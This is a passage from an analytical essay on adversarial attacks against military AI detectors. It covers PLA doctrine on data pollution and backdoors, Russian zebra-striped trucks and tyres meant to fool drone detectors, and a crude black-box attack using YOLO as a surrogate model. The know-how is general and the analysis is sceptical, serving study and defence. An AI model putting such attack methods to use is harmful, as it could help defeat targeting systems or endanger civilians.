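Armies hope that AI will shorten the total time, T. The sensor picks up a pattern on the target's surface in the first step, and the misleading data then passes to every later step that uses AI. Chen expects delays in finding and fixing the target, planning the strike and assessing the damage. Tracking involves little AI, so the pattern wouldn't slow it directly.

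To test this, Chen used *Command: Modern Operations*, a war game that anyone can buy. The blue side attacks an airfield that the red side defends. Both sides fly American aircraft. Blue has satellites, an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone, an E-3 radar plane and F-35 fighters, and red has air defences and F-22s.

| | Airfield without adversarial examples | Airfield with them |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
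| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition lost | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of the mission | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |
| Outcome | Blue destroys the target | Blue gives up |

In the second game the drone recognises the target only from about 3 nautical miles away, and red's air defences shoot it down.

These results are much less informative than they look, because nobody computed an attack. Chen represented the adversarial examples by lowering a number for how easily the drone can detect and identify the target, from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. A smokescreen or cloud could lower that number too. The game therefore shows that a strike gets harder when reconnaissance can't recognise the target, which was already obvious. An airfield is also an odd choice of target, because armies map each other's airfields years in advance. The blue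 commander already knew from intelligence that a target was there, but apparently had nobody to check the drone's pictures.

Chen needed the open literature for the argument but not for the war game. A workshop paper by one researcher is also not a Chinese military plan. Counting attack papers from military-linked institutions would give a broader view but be hard to interpret, because universities with defence contracts also do civilian work, and researchers who want to defend a detector have to attack it first.

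### Data, algorithms and computing power

Articles in the Chinese military press are closer to actual plans. In May 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described how to defeat an opponent that relies on AI. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, it recommended attacking three things at once:

- **Data.** Troops feed junk or corrupted examples into the opponent's systems. They also use coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and even imitate its engine vibration.
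- **Algorithms.** Crafted inputs and logic tricks confuse the opponent's models or send them on pointless searches.
- **Computing power.** Missiles or hackers destroy data centres and communication links, or jammers produce so much electromagnetic noise that the opponent's computers waste their capacity on it.

Some of this plainly comes from published research. Defense One cites a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks among its techniques, and academics had worked openly on all three for years. The rest is mostly older than modern AI, and an army would still think of bombing a data centre, jamming a radio link or disguising a tank without any machine-learning research.

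The exercises that Defense One describes show more of what troops practise than a newspaper article does, and they rely on decoys. In one, at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, the red side's commander set out dummy guns and equipment that imitated the signatures of real units. The blue side, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired at the fakes and revealed its own positions. By the time the organisers stopped the exercise, red had destroyed more than half of blue's firing units. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets so that its pilots would learn to tell them apart. Neither exercise seems to have used a pattern computed to fool a model. The Zhurihe account is a success story about a clever commander, so it is weak evidence of how often such decoys work.

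Chinese companies sell equipment for this kind of deception. Huaqin Technology offers camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors. JX Gauss makes full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that produce false radar targets. These products would have found buyers even if nobody had published an adversarial example. RealAI's RealSafe, by contrast, automatically builds test cases designed to fool a model, which is the skill taught in the attack literature. RealAI markets RealSafe for defence, but Defense One points out that such tools also improve the skills needed to attack someone else's model. The same is true of the free toolbox that DARPA paid to extend.

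Chinese writers also worry about China's own AI systems. In April 2025 PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on AI and amplify biases in its training data. It proposed adding deception to simulations and running war games in which officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice from a model. Lieutenant General He Lei argued in 2024 that life-and-death decisions should stay with people. Chen predicted that adversarial examples would slow the military use of AI until the models became more stable.

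Publishing research on adversarial attacks can also help defenders. Chinese officers who learn from it that image models are fragile will check the models more carefully, which makes the officers harder for the United States to deceive.

### Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks

From about August 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with old tyres on their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) favours the explanation that the tyres were meant to confuse the infrared seekers on cruise missiles Ukraine had begun using. These seekers compare their images with a stored library of targets, and tyres change what an aircraft looks like from above. Some observers thought instead that the tyres were crude armour against drones.

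Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, seemed to agree. She said in September 2024 that with tyres on an aircraft's wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She doesn't mention Russia in the remarks quoted by The War Zone, but she was very probably referring to Russian aircraft.

The tyres are still weak evidence that Russia used the attack literature. A missile's seeker can compare a picture with a stored one without using a neural network, and anyone who knew roughly how the missile finds its target could have thought of changing the aircraft's appearance.

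Russian trucks with bold white markings are a closer match. Pictures of them, showing KAMAZ and Ural models, spread online in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes, both covering most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War, when the Royal Navy painted ships in clashing geometric shapes so that submarine crews would misjudge the ships' course and speed.

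Ukraine had stepped up its drone attacks on supply roads up to 200 km behind the front. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, one of the drones is the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. An operator picks an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it without further steering. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana, reports that a Russian military blogger named the Hornet as the system the zebra paint on Russian trucks was supposed to confuse.

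Outside experts expect some effect but disagree about how much. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the drone's training pictures would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the trick might work better than many people realise. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, told France 24 that it would offer very little protection if the drone mainly used a thermal camera, because paint doesn't change a vehicle's appearance in infrared. Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI was less sure, because the Russians might combine the paint with thermal camouflage, or the paint might reduce the heat signature.

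The people closest to the fighting on both sides are more dismissive. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), the Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk says the paint won't stop his unit from burning the trucks. He gives no data, and he would be unlikely to admit it if the paint worked. But a Russian blogger who reported on the trucks, and who had no such motive, also thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms.

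Kolesnyk could be right about his own drones even if the paint confuses detectors. A person watching video will recognise a black-and-white truck at once, probably sooner than a green one. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. It could help during an automatic search along a road, before an operator looks at the video. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. That limits what the paint can achieve, but it could still prevent a strike if the software doesn't flag the truck and nobody notices it.

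None of these people gives a measured effect, and the spokesman declined to discuss specifics. Photographs of burnt-out striped trucks can't show whether the stripes work, because Ukrainian units publish their successes and have no pictures of the trucks they missed. A proper comparison would need striped and ordinary trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. If drones hit ordinary trucks on 5% of trips and striped ones on 4%, it would take about 6,700 trips of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the Russian army could collect such figures, and it would have good reason to keep them secret.

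### Computed patterns and unfamiliar paint

A computed pattern and a merely unusual one can both make a detector miss a truck. The averaging method behind the 3D-printed turtle can find the pattern that leaves a detector least confident that it sees a vehicle, but it needs a model to compute against, either the target itself or a surrogate. Painting zebra stripes on the truck requires no model, only a guess that the drone's training pictures contain no striped trucks.

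RFE/RL quotes Humphreys as saying that the paint pushes the vehicle "out of distribution". A trained model gives good answers for pictures like the ones it has seen, but its answers for very different pictures are partly a matter of luck.

The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and a score of 0.5 for a clean vehicle shows how much luck is involved. If paint covered the whole picture and moved every pixel by 0.5, half the brightness range, in a pattern unrelated to the weights, each pixel would shift the score up or down by 0.005. Most of these shifts would cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.005 × √10,000 = 0.5. About one pattern in six would flip the label, and another one in six would raise the score by 0.5 or more, strengthening the classification as a vehicle. A pattern of the same strength computed from the weights would lower the score by 50.

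The stripes may do better than this against a real detector, because they cover features it probably relies on. RFE/RL suggests two obvious ones, the dark green of army vehicles and the "Z" that Russia paints on them. But the comparison explains why a computed pattern can be as small as a sticker or a sheet on the roof, while the Russians painted whole vehicles, including the tyres.

Unfamiliar paint has one advantage over an attack built on a surrogate model, which may not transfer to the secret one. Stripes exploit a gap in the training pictures, and detectors that different companies train on ordinary trucks will mostly share that gap.

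The Russian trucks appear to carry unfamiliar paint, but the Russians could have designed the pattern without reading any papers on adversarial attacks. The stripes are broad and simple, two quite different designs turned up within days of each other, and both the look and the name have a century-old precedent. The Economist, in an article that the Argentine site Infobae published in Spanish, did connect the stripes with adversarial examples, including the turtle that a model misclassified as a rifle. But the only link it describes is that both cover expected features with unexpected ones.

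A mixed case is harder to rule out. A Russian engineer could have painted ten trucks in ten designs, run photographs of them through a public version of YOLO, and chosen the design it missed most often. That would be a crude black-box attack against a surrogate model, and the result might well look like zebra stripes.

Appearance will probably become a worse guide to whether an army is using adversarial patterns. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes computer-generated patterns of irregular cells in a fixed set of colours, which come much closer to the camouflage armies already use. Its experiments cover transfer across four generations of YOLO. *VFACamou* (2026) presents computer-generated camouflage clothing for hiding people from drones. The clothing blends into the surroundings and reduced detection by several detectors. Both papers state a military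 purpose. If an army adopted such a design, a photograph on social media would show a soldier in slightly unfamiliar camouflage and would probably go unnoticed.

### Repainting and retraining

Any advantage from the paint is likely to be temporary. Once enough striped trucks have appeared in drone footage, Ukrainian engineers can label them and retrain the detector. Humphreys told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the paint. A swirling design also appeared within days of the first reports, though nobody outside Russia knows whether it was a response to anything.

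How long a disguise works depends on how quickly each side adapts. Moore pointed out that if developers take six months to teach a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, and the other side puts something else there the next day, the developers have spent a great deal of effort for very little. As a rough guide, if retraining takes R days and an army repaints its trucks every P days, the paint works for a share R/P of the time, up to 100%.

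| Time to retrain and update the drones | Trucks repainted every 30 days | Trucks repainted every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 23% | 8% |
| 30 days | 100% | 33% |
| 180 days | 100% | 100% |

This overstates the painters' advantage, because it assumes that they repaint the whole fleet overnight. If they have 1,000 trucks and can paint 50 a day, a detector retrained within a week will recognize the new design before more than 350 trucks have it. Ukrainian companies already retrain often, and RAND's team thought that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks. Brave1's claim in Infobae that Ukraine adapts faster than Russia is therefore plausible, although Brave1 is not a neutral source.

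Ukrainian engineers may not have to wait for each new paint scheme to appear. Newdick notes that developers can train detection algorithms quickly in a digital environment. They could draw trucks in thousands of invented paint schemes and train the detector on all of them, so that it learns to rely on shape instead of colour. Newdick isn't sure how well such training would work against an endless supply of patterns. The paint might also make Russian trucks easier to find, because nothing else on the road looks like a zebra-striped truck, and a drone could learn to look for the stripes.

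But colour helps to separate military trucks from civilian ones, and both use the roads that Ukraine is attacking. De Cubber points out that nobody would want a detector trained on military buses to treat school buses as targets. In Modern Ghana's reprint, Marijan similarly warns that a detector that relies too heavily on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. This contest could therefore endanger civilian drivers, particularly if operators get used to approving what the software suggests.

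An army that recovered a working drone with readable weights could compute an adversarial pattern against the model in use, but it would need another drone each time the model was retrained. Encryption, which Ukrainian developers already use, would then slow down repainting with new patterns as well as the copying of hardware.

### The United States, Ukraine and NATO members

Western armed forces draw on the same research, and their involvement is in some respects better documented than China's. The US Army Research Laboratory took part in the MetaMind attack and also contributed to the simulated vehicle camouflage that Chen cites. Barker's article and the scope of SABER show that Americans also see other armies' detectors as targets.

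Europeans have worked on hiding their own equipment. In 2020, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the country's defence ministry, published a study of patches that hide large military assets such as aircraft from a drone's detector. They tested patches of different sizes and positions and found that a patch covering only a small part of an aircraft could keep it from being detected. They pasted the patches into aerial pictures, so the study has the usual weakness of digital tests. Chen cites this paper too, so a Dutch idea for protecting NATO aircraft reached a Chinese institute within two years.

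All these people needed the published work because they built directly on it. They also published their own results, except for what SABER keeps secret. Limiting only American publications would therefore leave a good deal of military research in circulation. This is a version of the argument that somebody else will publish anyway.

Western interest in field use has centred on decoys, as it has in China. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough because advanced algorithms would discount it at once. He wanted decoys that imitate an aircraft's signature and daily routine. Defense One recommends giving the units that play the enemy in US exercises their own AI reconnaissance and deception kits.

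Ukraine uses open research mostly to build detectors, and its known deceptions are physical. The War Zone judged in 2024 that Ukraine had used physical decoys more than Russia had. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) mentions Spectr, a Ukrainian long-range decoy designed to exhaust Russian air defences. Russia does the same with foam and wooden drones, which carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to resemble an armed Shahed. Defenders who can't tell the difference may fire a missile worth several hundred thousand dollars or more at a drone that costs less than $10,000. The designers of these decoys did not need research on neural networks to imitate a radar echo.

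Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk, where a fake radio call drew Russian soldiers out of a bunker, and later founded a company that makes and sells decoys. He wants armies to aim their deceptions at automated classifiers as well as at people, but he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

### Armed groups

Armed groups' documented methods of avoiding drones are much simpler than computed patterns. In 2013 the Associated Press published a list of 22 tips that al-Qaeda's fighters had left behind in Timbuktu, Mali. The tips included hiding under thick trees, putting reflective glass on car roofs, and setting out dolls and statues to imitate a gathering. The list is older than almost all research on adversarial examples, and its writers wanted to deceive the people watching the drones' video.

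Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no computed attacks by anyone, but a militia that used one to hide a pickup truck from a drone would have no reason to report it.

An armed group that wanted to try adversarial patterns wouldn't need an engineer, because finished patterns can reach people who have never read a paper. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, reports that Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity researcher, makes patterns for clothing and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance algorithms. These are for civilians who dislike roadside cameras, and a pattern computed against a roadside camera may have no effect on a detector that looks down from a drone.

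Many armed groups may not bother with printed adversarial patches, because they already drive ordinary civilian pickups. A detector that can find every pickup in a town is little help to an operator looking only for those carrying fighters. A conspicuous patch on the roof could even make those pickups easier to identify.

### How to recognise a published attack in combat

To show that someone had used a published attack in combat, investigators would have to establish that a computer had optimised the pattern, that the method came from the open literature, and that the pattern misled a detector in use. So far, none of these has been established for the striped trucks.

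The first is the easiest to test. Outsiders could reproduce the pattern from good photographs or a captured vehicle, put it on a digital model of the truck and run the pictures through several public detectors. They would then repeat this with 99 random patterns in the same colours, with shapes of similar size. If the real pattern were no better than the random ones, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of hiding the truck more often than all of them. If the zebra stripes ranked near the middle, they would be no more effective than other unfamiliar paint. A pattern that fooled every version of YOLO but few transformers would suggest that its designer had used YOLO as a surrogate.

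This test could miss a pattern computed against a secret model from a captured drone, because the pattern might not work on public detectors. In that case, only the drone's owner could run the comparison properly.

Linking the pattern to a publication takes different evidence. The simplest would be a match with a published image, such as the printable toaster patch or a pattern in a public dataset. A captured computer containing a public attack toolbox would also be convincing, particularly if the saved settings reproduced the pattern. An order to paint vehicles from a supplied template would show that someone had designed the pattern centrally, but not how.

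The effect is the hardest part to establish. Investigators would need the drone's recorded video, the detector's output, and enough passes over painted and unpainted vehicles to compare them. The effect could easily be small. In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a patch computed with full knowledge of a small YOLO detector made the detector miss only 6 of 33 boats. Ukraine probably has the recordings needed to check the Russian trucks. If it found that a published pattern worked, it would want to fix its detectors before the Russians painted more trucks, so the first solid proof that a published attack worked in combat may be classified.
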